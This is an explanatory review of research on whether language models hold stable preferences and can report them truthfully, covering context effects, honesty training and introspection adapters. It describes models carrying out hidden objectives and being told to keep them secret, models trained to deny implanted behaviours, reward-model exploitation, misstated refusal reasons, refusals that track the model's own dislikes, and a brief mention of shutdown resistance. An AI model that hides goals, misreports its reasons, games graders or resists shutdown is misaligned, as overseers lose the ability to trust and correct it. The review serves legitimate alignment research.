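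Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models' preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of them. The models' rankings also predicted some of their answers to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Rankings differed between models, but less among the more capable ones.

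If these rankings describe real preferences, some self-reports are false. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, but the researchers note that the model may deny this preference when asked directly.

### The same choices in different settings

A ranking can be consistent in one setting and still change in another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models and 50 outcomes. The model made each choice as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a neutral version, it was given only the question.

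The broad order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. Models preferred saving lives to receiving money, and receiving money to owing it, whatever they were writing. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings, so neither yes nor no would be a correct answer about that trade-off for Claude in every setting.

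The rates at which models traded one outcome for another also changed. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. That figure may exaggerate the instability, because each rate is one fitted value divided by another, and a small change in a value near zero can change the result a lot. When Trhlik and colleagues measured human lives against large sums of money, the rate still varied by a factor of about 1.9.

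Chance doesn't explain these shifts well. In a related experiment on Llama 3.3 70B's preferences between countries, changing the setting significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the sampling temperature. Of the five models, Claude was the most sensitive to the setting and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least. This is compatible with larger models having more coherent rankings, since a capable model may be consistent within each setting and also better at adapting to it. The results don't show whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the reader expected.

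Other results suggest that some preferences hold across settings, even if direct questions miss them. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, some models showed less concern for others in games than under direct questioning, and they did so in all three games they played. They gave a partner's earnings almost no weight, so a model that claimed to care equally about its partner would have been wrong in every game. The weight on environmental outcomes varied more from game to game, so a single statement about it would have been harder to judge.

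### Working for a preferred outcome

If a model prefers an outcome, we might expect it to work harder when good work would bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first used the models' choices to fit rankings of outcomes such as saving people of various nationalities, saving animals and adopting particular policies. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

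The researchers then entered the models in competitions to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. In one example, the prompt said that if the model's essay on bike lanes won, a sponsor would fund a project to save 60 giant pandas. For each model, three AI judges compared a piece written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking with a piece written for one in the bottom third. The judges did not see the prize.

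To check that the judges could detect a change in quality, the researchers also varied the prompts in other ways.

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first produced the better work |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome as prize | Dispreferred outcome as prize | 51.2% |
| Plea for the greatest possible effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
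| Harmful outcome as prize | No prize mentioned | 40.5% |

*Ties excluded. The wording in the third row varied with the task.*

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. Outcomes further apart in the ranking didn't produce a larger difference, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help. The models did no better work even with the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives than when nothing was at stake.

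This may not be a fair test of wanting. A surgeon may operate just as carefully on a stranger as on a friend while caring much more about the friend, and post-training similarly rewards a model for doing well whoever benefits. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, even a strong plea for effort didn't improve results on standard science, maths and coding tests, apparently because the models were already doing their best. The researchers therefore chose writing tasks that left room for improvement, but the preferred prizes still made no difference.

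The comparison with the plea for effort is weaker evidence than it appears from the numbers. The plea asks for a better essay, and an assistant can comply without wanting anything. The researchers needed it to show that the models could write better and that the judges would notice. It does show this, but not that any outcome could motivate the models. The harmful prizes are a closer comparison because they appeared in the same place in the prompt as the preferred ones. They included research on weapons targeting ethnic groups, which post-training had probably taught the models to avoid helping with. The poorer work may have been a partial refusal, but it still shows that the models took account of the prize.

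The prompt also told the models to focus only on the essay topic, which an obedient model might take as a reason to ignore the prize. A reader of the post objected that models could probably tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that their written reasoning rarely suggested this. The study had no human comparison, so we don't know how much better people would write about bike lanes if they were trying to save pandas. It also didn't include the most capable models of the time.

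This seems a fair test of whether these rankings describe goals in the sense used here. Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that they do for these outcomes, but the rankings still predicted the models' choices very well. A model's statement that it would rather save pandas than cockroaches may correctly predict what it would choose, even if the model wouldn't work harder to save the pandas.

### Advice, refusals and test scores

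Preferences may affect some kinds of behaviour and not others. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested five unnamed leading models. The researchers asked each model to choose between 72 possible donation recipients, two at a time. They also had it rank half of the recipients directly, which gave nearly the same order. Then, in separate conversations, they asked the model for advice or gave it work that would supposedly benefit a particular recipient.

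| Behaviour | Relation to the model's stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advising a user how to divide $100,000 | Rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions | Two models did slightly better for preferred recipients, one slightly worse, two neither |
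| Completing multi-step assistant and cybersecurity tasks | No significant difference |

The correlations for advice are very high, but asking a model which recipient a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers. The researchers had also acknowledged to the models that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to give their own opinion.

Refusals are better evidence, because nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing. The reasons the models gave for refusing also bear on whether their reports can be wrong. In the reading task, some models said they refused because helping would be cheating, but the pattern of refusals suggested that they disliked the recipient. If they refused out of dislike, they had a preference and their stated reason misrepresented it.

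Even where preferences were related to performance, the effect was tiny. One model's accuracy on the reading questions was 88.9% for its least-preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most-preferred. The longer tasks covered only ten recipients, which may be too few to detect a small effect.

Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training to be helpful may override the models' preferences when a user needs something done. If so, preferences might have more effect in a model with weaker helpfulness training. Or the preferences may be learned associations strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but too weak to guide the models' work. In that case, a report of the ranking would be accurate but would do little to help developers predict what the model will do.

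### Permission to answer "it depends"

Most of these experiments force a choice, which can make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. *Mind the Gap* tested what happens when 24 models can decline to choose. The researchers asked the models which of two values mattered more, drawing each pair from 16 values that included truthfulness and privacy. They also had the models choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where such values conflicted. In some versions, the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", and the researchers excluded those answers when ranking the values.

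| Neutral answers allowed | Match between stated values and choices in dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Never | Varied widely between models |
| Only when stating values | Much better overall |
| In both | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers about values raised the rank correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7, so models may have some idea which of their priorities are firm. Similarly, a model that declines the trivia questions it can't answer is right more often on the rest. But a model may also call two values equal because most people would find the comparison close, which requires no knowledge of its own priorities.

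Many models answered "depends" or "equal preference" to so many dilemmas that few choices remained from which to build a ranking, so the poor match in the last row doesn't show that they acted against their stated values. Some small Mistral models gave neutral answers almost every time. "Depends" may be an accurate report that the model has no general priority, or it may be a cautious habit from post-training. Forced choices are still worth studying because an agent at work often can't avoid choosing, but a forced choice alone can't show that the model already had a preference.

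### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model's choice of task is better evidence of preference if the model then has to do the task. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten developers this way in *AI Revealed Preferences*. In one experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and a long one with twice as many items. At the same output length, they generally chose the short version more often for tedious work, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models.

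In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers had first let the models write about anything they liked, then composed questions to prompt similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all nine types of real question. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. In a third experiment, on professional tasks, the models generally favoured scientific and technical work over real estate.

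The preferences were fairly consistent. More capable models' choices between questions formed fewer cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for imagined outcomes. But some models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest position bias, the link between capability and consistency weakened for questions and largely disappeared for professional tasks.

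The models' preferences also looked more alike in some situations than in others. When they could write anything, 84% of their essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. When they had free time with a web browser and a computer, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical images, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. A model that said it liked to reflect on memory could therefore describe its essays correctly without predicting how it would use a computer.

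The models had similar preferences between types of question, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79 between two models. Probably only a small share of the behaviour is specific to each model, so a model could describe many of its own preferences correctly just from information about what AI systems usually prefer.

### How far trained character reaches

Developers try to give assistants a character that holds in every situation. If they succeed, a model that describes this character will be right about itself even in situations nobody has tested.

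Some training does affect behaviour well beyond the situations it covers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models at Anthropic. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test where it had to make the decisions itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on scenarios like those in the test worked less well. It suppressed the behaviour that the test measured but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*.

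What a model learns from examples of good behaviour can also depend on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them. Models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. They might behave alike on cases close to the fine-tuning examples and differ elsewhere, so testing only on those close cases wouldn't show which values a model had.

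OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in similar settings. The effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, a model trained on documents about misaligned AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about aligned AI.

A trained character can be a real disposition in some situations and absent in others. This is a particular problem for self-reports, because the same training may teach the model to describe the character as if it applied everywhere. The description would then be accurate where the training had worked, including on tests that resemble the training, and wrong elsewhere.

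### Which wants a model could be right or wrong about

Models' broad preferences between outcomes are stable enough that a model's report of them can be right or wrong. A model that claimed to prefer nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease would almost certainly be misdescribing its choices. Preferences between kinds of task are probably stable enough too, at least when the model has to choose between two of them, but researchers have tested these in fewer settings.

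A model's report of its finer trade-offs has to include the setting. "I value one life in this region as much as two in that one" may be true of a model writing a news article and false of the same model writing a school essay. Many trained traits also depend on the setting, as did the resistance to shutdown described earlier, which varied with the model and what it stood to lose. Such wants are still real, but a one-line answer can't describe them accurately.

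The evidence is weakest for goals that a model would pursue across many situations without instructions. The experiments with prizes found no sign of such goals, but they covered only a few kinds of outcome and measured only writing quality. If a model has no such goal, "I have no settled goal" is the correct report, but a model might also say this because its training taught it to. Researchers would have to measure the model's behaviour in many settings to tell the difference.

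A model with unstable preferences could still have self-knowledge, because whether a preference changes with the setting is a fact about the model. Researchers could ask a model which of its choices would stay the same in a news article, a school essay and a Reddit post, then test whether it was right. A model that knew itself well would give definite answers about the stable choices and say "it depends" about the others. If researchers had measured a clear difference between the two kinds of choice and the model still couldn't tell them apart, the lack of a settled goal would not explain its poor report.

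## Whether training in one kind of self-report carries over to the other

If a model has a settled goal, the optimistic view is that training it on questions developers can check, such as whether it knows a trivia answer, would improve its reports about that goal.

Training a model in one kind of self-report could have three effects. It could make the model more candid, meaning more willing to state what it can already put into words. It could make the model better at predicting its own behaviour. Or it could give the model access to its goals, so that whatever steers its choices also shapes what it says about its goals. A candid model without this access would sincerely but wrongly deny having a hidden goal.

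### From admitting errors to admitting objectives

The most direct test concerns candour. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) turned 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, into 770 short dialogues. In each dialogue, the assistant answers a question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's turns, so the model learned to give some wrong answers and then admit them.

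They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective in its instructions, such as booking flights only with one airline even though it cost far more. The instructions also told the model to keep this secret. A control version of each task had no hidden objective. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had one, and scored its answers with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

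Precision is the share of admissions that were true, and recall is the share of cases with a hidden objective in which the model admitted it. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted one, so it scored 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 on average and made false admissions in at most 1% of control cases.

The researchers also asked the model what its objective was. They divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as disclosed only if the model gave it in at least half of ten repeated interrogations. The fine-tuned model disclosed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model disclosed none. Giving the model an innocent cover story to use made no difference in three of the four tasks. The fine-tuned model still carried out the hidden objectives about as often as before.

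Everything the model disclosed was written in its prompt, so the experiment measures willingness to disclose a goal and doesn't show that a model can discover one it acquired in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that a model trained on examples of behaviour might pursue an objective it can't put into words. In a further test, they questioned the fine-tuned model about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out. It was only slightly worse at detecting hidden objectives, though it gave fewer details. It could report an objective without having done the task because the objective was written in the text it was given.

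Disclosing the objective also meant disobeying an instruction. In a separate test where user and developer instructions conflicted, GPT-4.1 followed the developer's 72% of the time and the fine-tuned model 61%. Some of the apparent candour may therefore be disobedience, although the researchers doubt this is the main cause. The model also admitted to harm less often than to a hidden objective. Some of the objectives weren't clearly harmful, and the researchers also suspect that earlier human feedback had taught the model to avoid describing itself as harmful.

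### What the model has to practise admitting

The effect depended on the kind of mistake the model learned to admit. When the researchers supplied the wrong answers and trained the model only on the admissions, it disclosed no details of its objectives in any task. Apparently, the effect occurred only if the model was also trained to give the wrong answers itself.

Another experiment used questions so hard that GPT-4.1 kept giving the same wrong answer, which suggests that it took that answer to be right. Training the model to correctly call these answers false mostly removed the effect on hidden objectives, while training it to call them true restored much of it. The model seems to have become more candid from practice in reporting what it took to be true, even when it was mistaken.

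This may explain a disappointing follow-up. A forum post, *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, describes training on the model's own factual errors instead of deliberate mistakes. The model largely kept its accuracy on facts, but the training carried over much less to disclosing hidden objectives. The post gives no firm explanation, but a model may often not recognise its real errors as errors. Training it to admit them would then teach it to agree with the grader instead of reporting what it takes to be true.

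Training a model to admit factual errors can therefore also make it more candid about its objectives, at least when it can read the objective in its prompt. Rowan Wang and colleagues' honesty training, described earlier, likewise reduced lying about facts that the training hadn't covered. Neither result shows what a candid model would say about a goal that isn't in its prompt.

### Why checking answers doesn't guarantee honesty

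Even a model that answers perfectly wherever developers can check may not be honest elsewhere. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a version of this claim. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable:

honest answer = the y with the highest P(Y = y), given what the model observes and believes

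A grader can't reward honesty directly, because the grader can't see what the model believes. The grader can only reward answers that match the grader's own best guess:

rewarded answer = the y with the highest P(Y = y), given what the grader observes

In one example, a model learns to judge whether computer code is correct from examples that human engineers have labeled. An honest model could learn to say whether the code works, while an "evaluation simulator" could learn to predict what the engineers would say. Both would get full marks in training because all the engineers' labels are right. But if the code has a fault too subtle for the engineers to notice, the honest model reports it and the simulator calls the code correct.

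One theorem covers graders who make mistakes during training in a pattern that a model can learn. A model has to reproduce those mistakes to get the highest possible score, so every model that always gets that score is an evaluation simulator.

Another theorem covers graders who make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Honest models and simulators then earn the same reward in every training case, so a training method based only on behaviour, with no bias between equally successful models, can't rule out the simulator.

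The theorem shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't establish how likely honesty is, since real training may favour one solution over another. It also doesn't settle whether developers could do better by examining a model's internal state. The proof assumes that developers and the model divide the world into the same variables, which may not be true of a model's goals.

The paper is about facts about the world, but hidden goals raise the same problem. A model might learn to admit only what a well-informed grader could catch. It would then admit its trivia errors but deny a goal that no grader could detect. Li and colleagues' results can't distinguish such a model from an honest one, because a grader who had read the prompt would have known about the hidden objective.

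### From one confidence judgment to another

Even a candid model can report accurately on its behaviour only if it can predict what it will do. The closest skill that developers can easily train is predicting whether its own answer will be right. Kadavath and colleagues found that this training carried over only partly to unfamiliar tasks.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested whether training a model to report its confidence in one way carries over to a different way of asking. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on two tasks. In the rating task, the model answers a question and gives its confidence as a number. In the comparison task, it gets two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly.

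To create the training data, the researchers had the model answer each question repeatedly and measured how often it gave its most common answer. They then checked how often answers with that much agreement were right. For example, if 8 of 10 answers to a question agree, and answers with that much agreement are right 60% of the time, the model learns to state a confidence of about 0.6.

Training GPT-4.1-mini on school maths problems improved its confidence ratings on new ones. Their AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76, and their calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The next table shows the AUROC in subjects that the training did not cover.

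| Test questions | No training | Practice at rating | Practice at comparing | Practice at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Practice at rating also helped the model in three subjects it had not trained on (medicine, law and popular misconceptions), though less than in the subjects it had trained on. Calibration improved for medicine and law, but calibration error for popular misconceptions rose from 0.10 to 0.18.

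Training the model to compare questions made it better at choosing between two of them but did not improve its ratings of single questions. Comparison training can't teach a model which numbers to use, but that doesn't explain the result, because AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. Training on ratings didn't reliably improve comparisons either.

Training on both tasks gave GPT-4.1-mini its best ratings. It also improved Llama's ratings, but Llama was slightly worse at comparisons than after training on comparisons alone. So even joint training doesn't always produce a general skill.

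In both tasks, the model judges whether it will answer correctly. If training often fails to carry over between them, we have little reason to expect confidence training on its own to improve reports about goals.

### From one response to a tendency

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict features of their own response to a single prompt, such as its second word, as Binder and colleagues had done. They then tested whether the models had also become better at reporting their tendencies, such as giving way to users, which are closer to goals than the features of a single response.

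| Model | Accuracy about single responses | Correlation of reported with measured tendencies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% → 74% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34% → 70% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% → 65% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62% → 71% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

Every model became better at predicting single responses, but their reports about tendencies hardly changed. Showing the models the exact test questions made no real difference. Each correlation is an average over at most four tests, so the study could have missed a small improvement, but the gains on single responses were clearly larger.

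The researchers call this pattern "grain-locking": training at one level of generality improves self-reports only at that level. Training a model to predict its individual responses doesn't help it report its habits, and goals are usually more general than habits.

### A moving target

Developers could instead train a model directly on records of its tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar did this with 151 categories of yes-or-no questions about a model's behaviour. Different models mostly endorse the same behaviours, so predicting the raw rates would require little self-knowledge. But they differ in how much the wording affects them, so the researchers measured

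gap = endorsement rate when endorsing means "yes" − endorsement rate when endorsing means "no"

A model with a large positive gap tends to say yes regardless of the content. Each training example contained a few questions of one kind, and the model had to predict how many of 100 similar questions it would answer with yes. The correct answer came from the model's own record.

But the training also changes the weights that produce the behaviour, so a model that repeats its record perfectly may be describing how it behaved before training. To check for this, the researchers measured the behaviour again after training. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with its behaviour, and how much the gap had changed on average.

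| Model | Untrained predictions, original behaviour | Trained predictions, original behaviour | Trained predictions, new behaviour | Change in behaviour (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.74 | +0.93 | 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.94 | +0.95 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.85 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.71 | +0.72 | 4 |

The problem is clearest in Qwen, whose predictions fitted its original behaviour better than its new behaviour. Testing it only against the training record would therefore have overstated its self-knowledge. The researchers say that Llama, whose behaviour changed most, also partly describes its earlier behaviour. But in their table, Llama's predictions fitted its new behaviour better, so its result is hard to interpret.

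One possible remedy is to measure the new behaviour, train the original model on the new record and repeat until the two agree. The researchers would be looking for a record R such that

behaviour of the model trained on R = R

Gemma came close after one round because its behaviour hardly changed. For a model whose behaviour changes more, repeating the procedure might never lead to such a record.

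The gains were also narrow, since self-reports about exam knowledge and sycophancy did not consistently improve across the four models. In the demographic bias test, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But the correlation between Gemma's behaviour and other models' average behaviour also rose, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more typical. Only the remaining 0.29 can count as a gain in self-knowledge.

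Skill at self-prediction is therefore trainable, but most of the improvement stays close to the training examples.

### One add-on for many models

To test access to goals, researchers need models that learned what they are asked to report through training, not from a prompt. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report behaviours learned this way. They made several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a different implanted behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home.

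The researchers then trained a single adapter of extra weights to work with all these versions. They attached it to one version after another, asked each to describe its behaviour, and adjusted only the adapter so that the correct description became more likely:

loss = −average of log P(correct description | question, version + adapter)

The same adapter had to make every version describe its own behaviour, so memorising one description wouldn't work. A second stage of training trained the adapter to favour accurate descriptions over plausible but wrong ones.

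They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that other researchers had trained to deny their hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model with the help of an auditing tool and made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was correct in 59% of investigations, compared with 53% for the next-best method. The lead is modest, and an investigation counted as a success even if nine of the ten guesses were wrong.

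A harder test used a model much like the one Dietz and colleagues studied. It had 52 known habits that exploited biases in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. Over 100 questions, the model named 16 of these habits with the adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 had not been directly taught. But the model never said it was trying to get high scores, the goal behind all the habits.

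The adapter's training may explain this failure. Each version it had practised on had one main behaviour, and the correct answer described that behaviour, so the adapter never had to work out what several habits had in common. Alternatively, the model may have learned a collection of habits without any single goal that connected them. In either case, naming the habits could still help a developer who could infer the goal.

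### Does the adapter reveal knowledge or add it?

Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out an ability that models already have. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, adding one fixed set of numbers to the activations of a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. An addition this small could hardly store hundreds of descriptions, so most of the information probably came from the model. The researchers don't claim that this is introspection in the strict sense used by Binder and colleagues.

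The training carried over much better to new behaviours of familiar kinds than to AuditBench. With adapters trained on seven categories of behaviour, the Qwen model correctly described new behaviours from those categories 64% of the time. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 2% with one training category to 10% with five, then levelled off.

The adapter also worked less well for behaviours the original model had from the start. In one experiment, when researchers added two behaviours after training the adapter, models named them in 22% and 26% of answers. When the same behaviours were present throughout the adapter's training, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. A goal that a model learned in ordinary post-training would resemble this harder case.

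The adapter also often makes a model claim one of the behaviours from the adapter's training when the model has none of them. Llama 3.3 70B makes false admissions even without an adapter. When Cooney and colleagues asked it 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and trained behaviours, it made false admissions on four, including that it had a hidden objective. An increase in admissions is therefore not enough to show that a model has access to its goals.

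### Changes that nobody planned

Developers most need reports about changes they didn't intend. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied such changes in 213 fine-tuned models downloaded from a public site. Most of the people who made these models weren't trying to weaken their refusals, but fine-tuning can do that even when the training examples are harmless.

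The researchers measured how readily each model complied with 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each category they calculated

safety shift = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the original model

A positive shift means the model has become riskier. The researchers trained adapters to make models report whether they had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same. Their improved adapter processes the original model's output and the changes from fine-tuning separately. They compared this adapter with a probe of the model's activations and with a baseline that always gives the most common answer in the training data.

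| Test | Base model | Adapter | Probe | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | Qwen3 14B | 73% | 66% | 65% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 51% | 54% |
| Familiar models, new categories | Qwen3 14B | 67% | 65% | 44% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 65% | 45% |
| New models, new categories | Qwen3 14B | 56% | 45% | 48% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 52% | 47% | 51% |

Without an adapter, the models were right 13% to 32% of the time, worse than random guessing. The adapter helped a lot, but when both the model and the category were new, it beat always guessing the most common answer by only eight percentage points for Qwen and one for Gemma.

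The probe did nearly as well as the adapter in some tests and better in one. The adapter's correct answers may therefore come from a similar kind of classification, without the model understanding more broadly how it has changed. The adapter can also produce written descriptions, which an AI judge rated much higher than those the models gave without it. But these descriptions are of changes in safety, and a model can become more willing to answer harmful requests without acquiring a new goal.

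### Access without practice

As Plunkett and others found, models can also gain access to preferences without any training in self-report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same method to train Qwen3 models to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with random weights for five features. For example, a character choosing between hotels might care a lot about noise and little about room size:

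value of an option = Σ weight × (feature − lowest possible value) / (highest − lowest possible value)

The training examples showed which option to choose but never stated the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to report the weights. They then compared its reports with the weights implied by its choices.

| Training of Qwen3 32B | Choices and intended weights | Reports and choices |
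|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 steps | +0.82 | +0.25 |
| After 3,000 steps | +0.92 | +0.83 |

*Figures are correlations.*

The model learned to choose well long before it could report how it was choosing. The smaller Qwen models also learned to make good choices, but they never learned to report their new preferences accurately. Two of them tended to report the opposite of the preferences their choices showed.

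The difference may depend on where in the network the preferences are stored. When the researchers removed the effects of training layer by layer, the version with accurate reports responded to the removal five or six layers earlier. They suggest that the network can report a preference only if the information is available early enough. Training all 40 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model produced poor reports, but training only the first 10, 15 or 20 produced much better ones.

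If this is right, candour training might do little for a preference stored too late in the network, because the model wouldn't be withholding anything. But these preferences were simple, with five numerical parts, and belonged to characters the model was asked to imagine. Atkinson and colleagues also caution that their results might not extend to more complex reports. Models can gain access to some trained preferences, but no study has shown that they gain it by practising on questions about knowledge.

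### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would train a model only to report what it knows, then test how well it reports a goal it acquired in training. Qwen3 32B after 1,000 training steps would be a good starting point, because its choices were already fairly consistent but its reports were poor. Researchers could give copies of it different kinds of practice, none involving preferences.

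| Group | Practice |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Stating its confidence before answering trivia questions |
| Candour | Giving wrong answers to trivia questions and then admitting them |
| Control | The same as the knowledge group, with the correct confidence levels shuffled between questions |

The control group would get as much practice at stating numbers as the knowledge group but would learn nothing about which questions it could answer. The researchers would then measure every copy's choices again, in case training had changed its preferences, and compare its reports with the new choices. None of the groups would get more practice at making choices, since that alone can improve reports.

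If the knowledge group reported its preferences more accurately than the other two groups, that would be the first direct evidence that practice in judging its own knowledge improves a model's access to its preferences. If only the candour group improved, the model probably already had the information but didn't report it until it was trained to be candid. If no group improved, training in one kind of self-report would not have carried over even to preferences much simpler than a real goal.

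The researchers would then need to repeat the experiment with a preference that belonged to the model itself and affected its behaviour in many settings. They could train copies of the model to favour different, randomly chosen outcomes when writing articles, giving advice and carrying out tasks. Before asking each copy what it was aiming at, they would check that it also favoured its outcome in new settings.

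A study of how a model distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones gives one reason to expect that training won't carry over. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites the study as an example of a model using separate circuits to answer questions about its knowledge, without examining its own activations. Practice on trivia might strengthen those circuits and leave reports about preferences unchanged.

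Steyvers and colleagues found that their models often did better after practising two kinds of judgment together, which suggests adding two more groups. Both would practise reporting the preferences of half the characters, and one would also practise on trivia. If the group that also practised on trivia was better at reporting the remaining characters' preferences, practice on knowledge would be helping, even if it wasn't enough by itself.
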